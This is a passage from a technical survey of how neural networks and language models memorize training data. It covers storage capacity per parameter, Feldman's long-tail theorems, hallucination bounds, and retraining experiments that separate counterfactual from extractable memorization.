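Several features of the set-up help to explain the low figure. The models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 weights, and only the fifth token counted towards it, although a model has to use the other four to tell the examples apart. Song and Ye also made memorizing harder by using strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They state that their maxima are amounts the models achieved, "not an architecture-wide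 capacity upper bound", so quoting 0.8 bits as the most a model can hold misreads their result.

The number of bits stored per weight can vary even within one experiment. Tan and colleagues also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, and found that they stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. An adapter in the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as one of about the same size in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

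| Source | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.51 at 16-bit precision, 3.83 at 32-bit |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random tokens | 3.04 after 16,000 steps, 3.95 after 256,000 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts | 2 at 1,000 exposures, 1 at 100 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, with filler | Invented facts, one token in eight | About 0.05 at 100 exposures |
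| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 0.785 to 0.830 |

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* goes further and disputes that storage grows in proportion to size. Its experiments used up to 49,920 random facts, showed each fact as many as 40,000 times, and tuned the training settings extensively. The width that a one-layer model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But width is only part of a model's size, and the embedding table, which holds a row of weights for every person, place or relation, also grew with the number of facts. A fixed number of weights still cannot hold an unlimited number of random facts, but the result makes it more likely that shorter training runs understate the limit.

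Capacity also affects how quickly a model memorizes. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorize a dataset rose roughly exponentially with the share of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 15 passes for a dataset that would fill 2% of the capacity and about 3,100 for one that would fill half. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorize random sequences after fewer presentations, and that large models can do so after only one. These tasks are artificial, but the results suggest that a large model may need far fewer repetitions to memorize a small dataset than exposure counts from small models imply.

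### When a fact is worth storing

The filler experiments show that other data can crowd out a set of facts. The knapsack theory of Gu and colleagues explains why this can happen suddenly. They imagine an ideal learner that achieves the lowest loss on new data that its capacity of M bits allows. A share r of the training data consists of facts, such as invented biographies, and the rest is web text. Each fact appears with probability p within the factual part, so its frequency in the whole mixture is r × p.

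The learner gives each bit of capacity to whichever use lowers the loss more. A bit stored about a fact is worth the fact's frequency, r × p, and this value stays the same until the facts run out. The value of a bit spent on web text starts high, because the first bits capture the most common patterns, and then falls steadily. Write s(M) for the amount by which one more bit lowers the loss on web text when the learner has already spent M bits on it. The facts become worth storing only when

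r × p > (1 − r) × s(M)

A small learner uses all its capacity on web text and learns none of the facts, even if it has room for all of them. A slightly larger learner reaches the point where another bit is as valuable for storing facts as for modeling web text. Every further bit then goes to the facts until all are stored, because they are equally frequent and therefore equally worth storing. After that, additional capacity goes to web text again.

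To predict where the threshold lies, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, C + A/M^α, as it roughly does in practice. C and A are constants, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as capacity M grows. The value of one more bit is then proportional to 1/M^(α+1), and the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing falls at the same rate. From the loss on their web data, they estimated α at 0.283, which gives an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they mixed in 10,000 biographies with very different frequencies and looked for the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 times.

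The jump is clear in training experiments. Gu and colleagues trained models with 70 million weights on 32 billion tokens of web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When the biographies made up 20% of the tokens, the models got 0.4% of the details right, which is no better than guessing. At 30% they got 7.3% right, and at 45% they got 58.1%. A model with 410 million weights and four times as many biographies had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% or less of the tokens, and about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

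The smaller model had enough capacity for the biographies. The details of 320,000 people come to only about 15 million bits, and the model learned 87% of them when biographies made up 80% of its data. Longer training helped little when biographies were a small share of the data. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as that share shrank, so even 3,000 exposures were not enough.

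Another experiment suggests that more data doesn't simply dilute what a model stores. Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20% of the training data and varied how many people they covered, so each person appeared more often when there were fewer people. The 410-million-weight model got 39.8% of the details right with 720,000 people, but only 1.2% with 800,000. Each biography appeared just 10% less often, so if the model's capacity were spread evenly over the people, accuracy would have fallen by only about a tenth.

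Real data gives weaker support. Gu and colleagues tested three families of released models on questions drawn from Wikipedia's companion database, using page views as a stand-in for how often a fact occurs in training. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity required again fell roughly as a power law, but at a different rate in each family. When they used this pattern to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion weights. They also expect sharp jumps to be less visible in a mixed source such as Wikipedia, where each kind of fact may have its own threshold. On real Wikipedia biographies, though, discarding half of the people let a model learn four times as many facts in total.

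Because of the thresholds, tests on small models are a poor guide to what large models memorize from the same data. Adding copies of a document to the training data can have the same effect as adding weights to the model.

The model of Morris and colleagues could recite the hostel sentence, even though the theory seems to imply that text occurring only once should fall below any threshold. That implication would help the capacity argument, but it depends on a learner judged only on new data, which gains nothing by memorizing a sentence that never recurs. Actual training lowers the loss on the training examples themselves, including the odd ones, and repeated passes count as exposures. If the runs on web text were as long as those on random strings, the model had seen the hostel sentence thousands of times.

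## Theorems on why rare examples must be memorized

A learner that has seen a sentence only once usually can't predict whether anything like it will appear again. Starting from this uncertainty, Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data has a long tail, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy has to memorize the labels of rare examples, including many that turn out to be useless.

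He started from a puzzle about image and text classifiers, which often get 95–100% of their training examples right but only 50–80% of new ones. The training examples they get right include mislabeled pictures and oddities that no general pattern could predict. Many of the most accurate classifiers fit their data this closely, even though standard theory treats such fitting as a risk that training methods should restrain.

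### Feldman's model

Feldman divides data into N kinds, for example photographs of one species of bird from one angle. All examples of a kind have the same label. The learner gets n randomly drawn labeled examples and has to predict the labels of new examples from the same source. Each kind's frequency is drawn at random from a list given to the learner, and its label is drawn separately. The list shows roughly how many kinds are common and how many are rare, but not which ones. In the case that matters most, a kind's label also can't be inferred from the other kinds, so the learner needs an example of that kind.

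The theorem counts unfitted singletons, meaning those to which the trained model gives the wrong label. It states that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ1 × expected number of unfitted singletons

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible learner with the same number of examples, so it already includes the unavoidable mistakes on kinds that never turned up in training. The factor τ1 is the expected frequency of a kind, given that exactly one of the n examples belongs to it. A kind with frequency α turns up exactly once with probability n × α × (1 − α)^(n−1). Averaging the possible frequencies, each weighted by this probability, gives

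τ1 = E[α² × (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α × (1 − α)^(n−1)]

where E stands for the average over all the frequencies that a kind might have.

The proof is fairly short. If a model has the wrong label for a kind, it gets every future example of that kind wrong, so its error rises by the kind's frequency. Fitting a singleton adds no error, because its label is correct for the whole kind. Labels and frequencies are drawn separately, so a singleton's label gives no information about how common its kind is. Each singleton the model fails to fit therefore adds the same amount to the expected error, τ1, which is the expected frequency of its kind. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appeared twice, three times and so on, with larger values in place of τ1.

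### Why outliers have to be fitted too

Feldman distinguishes atypical examples, which belong to uncommon kinds that will come up again, from outliers, which belong to kinds so rare that they almost certainly won't. In one of his illustrations, with n = 10,000, half of the data comes from 5,000 atypical kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, and the other half comes from 50 million outlier kinds, each with a frequency of one in 100 million.

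A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about 1,840 atypical singletons and 5,000 outliers. Of all future data, 18.4% will be of the same kinds as the atypical singletons, and only 0.005% of the same kinds as the outliers. A learner given the frequencies would memorize the 1,840 atypical singletons and ignore the outliers. But examples in both groups are the only ones of their kind in the training set, and nothing else in the data distinguishes the groups, so each singleton has a 27% chance of being atypical. If there are two possible labels and the learner ignores all singletons and guesses, its error rises by about 9 percentage points. To avoid this, it has to memorize all 6,840 labels, although 5,000 of them barely reduce its error.

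The same reasoning applies to some labeling mistakes. If a mislabeled picture is the only one of its kind, the learner can't detect the mistake, so it should fit the label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. If there are many other examples of that kind, the learner can use them to detect the mistake, and memorizing the wrong label can only do harm.

The theorem matters only if a good share of the data comes from kinds with frequencies near 1/n, which appear about once per dataset. Feldman also proves the converse, that if every kind is either much more common or much rarer than that, τ1 is negligible and the learner can ignore its singletons with almost no increase in error, however many there are.

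Under Zipf's law, many kinds have frequencies near 1/n. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ1 is about 0.47/n. The rarest kind has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so guessing on a typical singleton adds about five times as much error as guessing on one of the rarest kind. Suppose there are ten equally common labels and the learner guesses on every singleton. It gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest achievable error of 15%. With two labels, guessing adds 4 points to a lowest achievable error of 8.5%.

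Feldman also shows that label memorization, averaged over the training examples, equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. If a classifier is 100% accurate on its training data and 70% accurate on new data, its average memorization score is about 0.3. He and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on real image datasets by retraining models without chosen examples.

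### Tasks that require whole examples

On its own, this theorem does little to weaken the average capacity argument, because labels contain little information. Choosing one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, so the labels of all 8,500 singletons in the Zipf example come to about 28,000 bits. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved a much stronger result in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*. They constructed tasks with n examples of d bits each, in which every learner with near-optimal accuracy has to retain on the order of n × d bits about its training data, a constant fraction of the whole dataset. The result holds for any training method and any type of model.

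Their measure is a strict form of unintended memorization. It uses the exact source of the data in place of a reference model, so it counts only accidental details of particular examples, which are irrelevant to the task.

In one task, each example consists of yes-or-no features, and the learner must name the cluster that a new example belongs to. Brown and colleagues ran experiments with 1,000 features, 500 clusters and 500 training examples. In each cluster, all members share the same values for about 170 randomly chosen features. The other 830 are set by separate coin flips for each member.

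Two members of a cluster agree on the 170 fixed features and about half of the others, or about 585 in total. Examples from different clusters agree on about 500, give or take 16, so one stored example is enough to recognize new members of its cluster reliably.

Storing only the 170 fixed features would also be enough, but a learner with a single example can't find them, because a "yes" that every member of the cluster shares looks exactly like a "yes" from a coin flip. Keeping a random quarter of the features doesn't work well either, because a new example would match its own cluster on about 146 of the 250 stored features, and an unrelated cluster on about 125, give or take 8. With several hundred clusters, another one will often match just as well by luck. The learner therefore has to keep a large part of the example, although 83% of it is noise.

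To prove this, Brown and colleagues treat learning as a two-player game. Alice sees one example from each of k clusters and sends Bob a message, which corresponds to the trained model. Bob then sees a new example and has to name its cluster. A fairly short message would be enough to check whether the example belongs to one particular cluster, but to let Bob choose among all k clusters, the message must contain on the order of k × d bits. Their method can't prove a lower bound above about 0.72 × k × d bits, though they conjecture that the message needs nearly all k × d.

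For a second task, a simplified version of language modeling, they did prove that near-optimal learners retain whole examples. Each kind has its own random string of d bits. A training example gives the name of the kind and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by mistake. The label is the next bit. At test time, the model gets the beginning of the same string, cut off somewhere else, and again has to predict the next bit. Any bit of the training example could be the answer, so the model has to keep them all. It also has to keep the flipped bits, because it can't identify them from one example. If 5% of the bits are flipped, the flips make up about 29% of the information that a near-optimal model stores about a singleton.

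A model could hold an example in its weights in a form that nobody can decode with a realistic amount of computing, and Brown and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether this happens. They therefore attacked models that they had trained on the cluster task, using programs that could only query a model. The programs searched for the features that made the model most confident in a given singleton's label. They recovered practically every bit of the singletons from simple linear classifiers, and the better of two attacks recovered about 98% from small neural networks. In one run, an attack could already recover almost 90% of the bits when the network still misclassified nearly every new example from those clusters.

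These attacks are good evidence that ordinary training stores such examples in a readable form. But each cluster had its own label, and the attacker knew which labels belonged to singletons. Someone trying to recover a page from a language model usually has less information.

### More examples of a kind reduce the requirement

The bounds of Brown and colleagues cover only singletons. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) analyzed the case where the learner has more examples of a cluster. Their learner must decide whether a new point comes from the cluster or from the background. In the main version, the cluster consists of points scattered with Gaussian noise around an unknown center in d dimensions, and its members resemble each other just enough for one training example to suffice.

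They prove that a learner whose error is clearly below the 50% of random guessing must retain on the order of d/n bits of irrelevant detail, where n is now the number of examples from that one cluster. They also give a simple method that needs hardly more than this, so the bound is nearly exact for n up to about √d.

With more examples, the learner can store fewer coordinates. It averages its n examples, which cancels part of the noise because the random deviations point in different directions, and then keeps only m of the d coordinates. A true member matches the stored average by an amount proportional to m/√d, while chance matches are around √(m/n). The true match exceeds the chance matches once m reaches about d/n, which is essentially every coordinate with one example and 1% of them with 100 examples.

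The proof that no learner can do better relies on the weak resemblance between members of a cluster. Whatever a model retains about its training examples gives much less information about a new one. To hold one bit about a new example, the model has to hold about d/n bits about the training examples. The "strong data processing inequality" in the paper's title describes this loss of information.

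For clusters defined by a few fixed yes-or-no features, as in the task of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2^(2n), so each further example divides it by four. A coin-flip feature has an even chance of agreeing with the next example, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining coin-flip features. This doubles the share of fixed features among the remaining candidates, and the number of features the model needs is inversely proportional to the square of that share. This holds while n is small compared with the logarithm of d. With more examples, the learner can identify the fixed features almost perfectly and keep a short list of them.

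The n examples have to be different members of the cluster. A thousand copies of one example all contain the same noise, so averaging them does not cancel it. Collecting more photographs of a rare bird reduces the need to memorize any one of them, but duplicating the only photograph does not.

### Facts seen once and false statements

These theorems concern classifiers, but a related result applies to models that generate text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a post reporting that someone had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The publication year of *The Shining*, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is arbitrary in the same sense. The theorem does not cover sums and other facts that follow from rules.

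The theorem rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. In Feldman's Zipf example, 17% of the training examples are singletons, and about 17% of new examples belong to kinds the learner has never seen. The learner can only guess among ten labels for those, so the lowest achievable error is 15%.

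Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the probabilities with which it generates statements match, on average, how often those statements occur in real text. Suppose half of all posts about lunch report a meal that appears only once in the training data. Then about half of future posts will report meals that aren't in the training data, and a calibrated model has to give about half of its probability to such meals. The model can't distinguish true reports of these meals from plausible false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so about half of the lunch reports it generates will be false.

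With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data, and if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the bound is

false-statement rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the dataset is large and there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version with weaker assumptions, but its error term grows with n. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, that version becomes empty once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements per fact. In a later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". Their bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of prompts that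 appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer.

The bound applies even to a model that has stored every training fact perfectly, because the false statements come from the probability it gives to facts missing from its training data. The results therefore do not prove that models fail to store facts they have seen once, and a chatbot that invents details about obscure people may have memorized the details of many others. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for false statements about facts that usually appear several times, such as the titles of books and articles. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of invented references. False statements are not inevitable, since further training can reduce them if the developer accepts a less calibrated model.

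### How realistic the assumptions are

Feldman's inequality holds for any pattern of labels, but fitting a singleton requires memorization only if the learner couldn't have predicted its label from the rest of the data. Real labels are often partly predictable. Feldman points out that a simple rule may exist but be too hard for any practical training method to find, in which case the learner still has to memorize. For text, this suggests that the theorems apply to only the parts of a rare page that the learner can't predict, such as a choir treasurer's telephone number.

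Feldman also has to assume that fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its kind. Otherwise a developer could change a model's answers on the training examples without affecting its accuracy on anything else. He proves that the assumption holds for some simple classifiers and argues that neural networks are likely to behave similarly.

Brown and colleagues assume that the kinds are independent, so a learner that knows one can infer nothing about the others. They concede that this is "a significant simplification for a model of natural language or images". In their view, memorization requires only that examples mix useful with irrelevant information and that the learner can't separate the two. They expect weaker bounds to hold without independence, but they haven't proved any. Their view is plausible, since a learner often can't tell which details of an unfamiliar document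 matter. But related documents would help it rule out some of the irrelevant details, and nobody knows how much this would lower the number of bits.

In some experiments, certain training techniques made a network worse at memorizing random labels without noticeably reducing its accuracy on real data, which seemed to contradict the theory. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted their real training data nearly perfectly while getting at most 78% of new examples right, so they were still memorizing many real labels. Only two techniques left part of the real training data unfitted, and with those two, networks that were worse at memorizing random labels were also less accurate.

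The requirement of near-optimal accuracy is the most serious limitation when applying the theorems to large language models. The bound of Brown and colleagues does not apply to a mediocre learner. Feldman's bound is more informative about such learners because it quantifies how much each unfitted singleton adds to the error. The 2025 bound for a single cluster applies to any learner that clearly beats guessing, but a learner with many clusters to recognize can still leave some of them unlearned.

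The results also depend on the amount of data. With N equally common kinds, a dataset somewhat larger than N × log N examples will usually contain no singletons. Web text probably never reaches that point, because a larger crawl also brings in new rare kinds. Kalai and Vempala note that under Zipf's law and similar distributions, the share of entities seen exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows.

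Feldman and colleagues extend the argument from clusters to language models by analogy. They reason that a language model classifies contexts by their next token and represents similar contexts as nearby points, and that these points form clusters with long-tailed frequencies. Each claim is reasonable, but together they don't amount to a theorem about a particular model.

### What the theorems imply for capacity

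The limit on what a model can store in total still applies. If memorizing singletons is necessary for accuracy, a model with too few bits will be less accurate on rare kinds. Suppose each of the 8,500 singletons in the Zipf example takes 1,000 bits to store, and the model has 4 million bits available for them. It can store 4,000 and has to guess on the other 4,500, which adds about 4 percentage points to its error. Storing only the useful singletons would reduce this error, but the useful ones can't be identified during training.

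Limiting memorization reduces accuracy more for groups with little data. Feldman calculates the effect of a limit, such as compression, that keeps every label's memorization score at or below 0.5. In a task with 5,000 kinds and ten labels, the limit adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points for a similar group with 10,000. He cites later experiments in which compressed networks lost the most accuracy on atypical examples. Training with differential privacy, which also limits memorization, has a similar effect.

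The 2025 trade-off shows how misleading an average can be. Feldman and colleagues extend the trade-off to mixtures of clusters and obtain almost the same bound for d-bit examples. For example, a dataset with d = 1 million might contain 100 singletons and 99 clusters of 100 examples each. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a near-optimal learner needs about a million bits for each singleton, but only 10,000 bits for each larger cluster, or 100 bits per example. The average over all 10,000 examples is about 10,000 bits, 1% of the size of an example. The average capacity argument would imply that the model contains no example, although it contains practically all of the 100 singletons.

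A large language model can't be near-optimal on the whole long tail. The model with 70 billion parameters described earlier has room for at most 0.6% of its training passages. If 6% of those passages were singletons with unpredictable content, it could store at most a tenth of them, and the theorems don't determine which ones. A system that looks facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights can avoid some of the errors this causes.

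The theorems also don't prove that anyone can extract verbatim text. They concern labels or bits of information, and a model can hold many bits about a page even if no prompt makes it produce the exact words.

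## Experiments that retrain without chosen examples

Feldman's theorem describes an idealized source of data made up of neatly separate kinds. The natural way to test whether real networks need to memorize rare examples is to train a network with an example and again without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020) did this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, the first direct test of the long-tail theory. They used three standard image collections: ImageNet (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories), CIFAR-100 (50,000 small pictures in 100 categories), and MNIST (handwritten digits).

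### Scoring every example with the same models

Measuring an example's label memorization score takes more than two networks, because training starts from random weights and so gives different results each time. A researcher who left out one example at a time would need millions of training runs to estimate every score in a set of 50,000 examples to within about 0.1.

Feldman and Zhang left out many examples at once. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the photographs, and 4,000 networks on each of the smaller collections. About 1,400 of the ImageNet networks trained on any given photograph, and the other 600 did not. The photograph's score is the share of the 1,400 that classify it correctly minus the share of the 600 that do. The same 2,000 networks provide the scores for every photograph. Comparing the two groups on a test photograph instead measures how much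 the training photograph helps with that test photograph.

This shortcut slightly changes what is measured. If a photograph has one near-twin in the collection, about 30% of the networks trained without the photograph were also trained without the twin, so the photograph can get a fairly high score even though deleting it alone from the full collection might change nothing.

Influence functions require less compute than retraining. They use a single trained network to estimate how its predictions would change if one example had slightly less weight in training. Usynin and colleagues prefer retraining when enough compute is available, because deep networks violate the assumptions behind influence functions and the estimates often agree poorly with the results of actually deleting an example.

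### What the deleted images were worth

About 32% of the ImageNet photographs scored 0.3 or more. Storing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, so storing the labels of all these photographs takes about 4 million bits. The network has about 25 million weights, which is enough capacity to memorize these labels.

When Feldman and Zhang removed these photographs and retrained, accuracy on the test set fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of photographs at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The gap of 0.8 points is modest, but it probably understates the value of the useful examples, because the high-scoring set includes mislabeled and unrecognizable pictures that contribute little or nothing, and the random set also contains some memorized photographs. A more basic weakness is that deleting a photograph removes everything the network could have learned from it,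 including any general pattern. The test therefore shows that these photographs are valuable without establishing that the network had to memorize them to benefit.

The evidence from single test images is stronger. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same category in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

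| Collection | Strong pairs | Test images in them | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |

The theory predicts this pattern because, if the training data contains only one example of a rare kind of image, the network's success on the next image of that kind should depend on that example. In most of the pairs, the two images look alike to a human.

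On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the strong pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained 100 new networks. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, about 9% of the test set, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. The removed images had therefore mainly helped the networks classify those particular test images.

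Some of these pairs are artifacts of CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. Almost all the pairs in which the training image raised accuracy on the test image by more than 40 points were of this kind. They show that memorization helps on this test set, but are little evidence of how it helps with new pictures. In more than 80% of the pairs, the gain was below 40 points, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

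The thresholds were also a choice. Feldman and Zhang chose 15 points because two independent sets of 2,000 networks then selected largely the same CIFAR-100 pairs, with about 82% in common. A lower threshold would have included more pairs, but also more that qualified by chance. The 2.92% figure is therefore best read as the share of ImageNet test images that depend strongly and detectably on a training image, excluding those with weaker dependence.

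MNIST shows almost no effect. This fits the theory, since digits vary little and each has thousands of examples, but it also means that the case for memorization depends on the data. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to score images from ten CIFAR-100 categories in networks trained on 10, 20, 50 or all 100 categories. The scores of the same images rose as categories were added. Dividing the network's capacity by the number of images would suggest the opposite, because each image's share falls tenfold between the smallest and the largest training set. Part of the rise is probably because a network that has never seen an image is less likely to classify it correctly when there are more categories to choose from.

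### Whether networks could do without it

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, had earlier reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the long-tail theory. They defined memorization as the way networks behave when trained on noise, such as images with random labels, and compared this with training on real data. After one pass through real data, largely the same examples were easy for networks with different starting weights. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. The networks also learned simple patterns before they fitted noise. Some training techniques, above all dropout, made networks worse at fitting random labels but not at classifying real images, as if memorization were unnecessary. Feldman's theory already had to explain this effect.

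Feldman had earlier replied that such networks still fit their real training data, and he and Zhang add that the networks also memorized a significant share of the random labels. The reply is convincing because fitting a whole dataset of random labels takes far more memorization than fitting the rare images in a real one, so a network can lose much of its ability to fit random labels and still fit the rare images. Another result from Arpit and colleagues is consistent with this. Only some of the training examples strongly affected later training on real data, whereas nearly all did on random data.

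Newer evidence is mixed. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) also gave each training image a random label and trained a small extra layer to predict it from the network's internal representation of the image. The rest of the network learned only the real categories. On ImageNet, the extra layer still got about 70% of the random labels right, so the representation carried enough detail to tell most training images apart. They then penalized the network whenever this prediction succeeded, until the extra layer did no better than guessing. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet, to 68.5%, but fell on CIFAR-100 even under a light penalty.

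The CIFAR-100 networks still fit their real training labels as well as before, but their test accuracy fell. The gap between training and test accuracy, which equals average label memorization, therefore widened even though the random labels had become unreadable, so the penalty suppressed something other than label memorization. The ImageNet result is harder to dismiss because the gap narrowed and accuracy improved. It refutes the simple claim that reducing memorization always lowers accuracy, but it is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which compares a learner with the best possible one. A network that gets a third of its test images wrong may have other faults, and the benefit of correcting them can outweigh the loss of some rare examples.

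### The same design applied to text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested the theory on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and what topic a question belongs to. They used influence functions to rank the training examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained five times. Removing the top 30% of the film reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference is about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, which would be weak evidence alone, but the other two tasks showed the same pattern.

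The most memorized examples were also unusual in ways the researchers could check. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, an average of 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. Many reviews in that tenth praised a film before condemning it. In the sentence task, one highly ranked example depended on the fact that an iPod is an MP3 player, and the two terms appeared together only once in the training data.

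Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues ran the main study of this kind on models that generate text, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models with 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents. A document's score is the share of its tokens that models trained on it predict correctly, minus the share for models not trained on it.

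On the news collection, models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones, so the average score was about 0.165. Tables, recipes, text in capital letters and documents that mix languages scored highest. One report in capitals scored 0.65. News stories about specific events scored lower, and pages generated from a template scored close to zero. Two notices about stock options that differed mainly in the company and the figures both scored about 0.036. The documents hardest to predict also had low scores, because even the models trained on them had not learned them well. A low score can therefore mean that a text is commonplace or that the model failed to learn it.

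Zhang and colleagues also measured how much one training document helped with documents outside the training set. The largest effects came from near-copies. For example, a news agency's story about a book by Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy by 12 points on almost the same story from another website. Documents with scores above 0.4 usually helped less, probably because many were badly formatted text that contained nothing useful for predicting other documents. These results confirm that a single document can have a large effect on a language model. But they are weaker evidence than the image experiments that memorization improves performance on new material, because much of the improvement was on text that nearly copied the training documents.

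### Rare items in new combinations

Feldman and Zhang could detect a benefit only if a test image resembled a particular training image. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied another possible benefit, in which a model combines several rare items it has never seen together.

Their theorem concerns a linear model, which adds up a contribution from each feature of an example. Suppose a rare feature occurs once in training, alongside common features whose contributions the model has already learned. Subtracting those contributions from the correct answer leaves the rare feature's contribution, which the model can then use in any combination of features. If the training answers contain random errors with variance σ², each rare feature adds an error of about σ², so a test example that combines t of them has an error of roughly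 σ² × t. This works because most training examples contain at most one rare feature. If two rare features occur together and nowhere else, the model can't separate their contributions.

In one experiment, neural networks had to add the digits shown in three images. The researchers added ten characters from other alphabets, assigned them the values 0 to 9, and showed each one in a single training example. Each test example combined two of these characters. Three networks that processed each image separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18 when they fitted the training data almost exactly. With strong weight decay, which prevented such a close fit, their losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the three images from its first layer on, had a test loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay, although it also fitted its training data.

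The theorem and the failure of the fourth network both make sense, because memorizing a rare item helps with new combinations only if the model stores the item separately from its surroundings. The weight-decay comparison is less conclusive, because strong weight decay affects everything a network learns, not just its memory for ten characters. The test also reused the same ten images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were small and that memorizing a mislabeled rare item could do harm in every combination where it appears.

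### Why both rare and repeated text seem to be memorized most

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, documents with many near-duplicates had low scores. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of duplicates and the score was −0.39. In extraction studies, however, extractable memorization rises with repetition, which *FictionalQA* (2025) describes as the most widely corroborated result in the field.

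Both findings are correct, because the two methods measure different things. Copies elsewhere keep a document's counterfactual memorization low, as the town directory did for the choir treasurer's number. If a document has ten other copies in the collection and each model trains on a random quarter, about 94% of the models not trained on the document will have trained on at least one of its copies. Extraction does not depend on which copy a model learned from.

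Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found that records with near-duplicates had lower counterfactual memorization than unique records but were easier to extract from the same models. They further trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of the records, 1,000 were unique, and the rest came in groups of five that differed by a word or so in the answer. Counterfactual memorization, the average drop in a model's loss on a record when that record is included in training, was 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. But when the researchers asked the models the questions, the average similarity between the models' answers and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 for unique records and 0.36 for those with near-duplicates.

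Removing all copies of a passage together shows what they contribute as a group. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token passages that each model completed word for word from the first 25 tokens. A model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000. They deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained from scratch. Up to 40% of the passages still came out verbatim. For the rest, the retraining is direct evidence that exact copies had caused the completion. When the researchers also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% survived, mostly predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals. They searched for the origins of a random sample of the surviving passages and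 found near-duplicates of every one.

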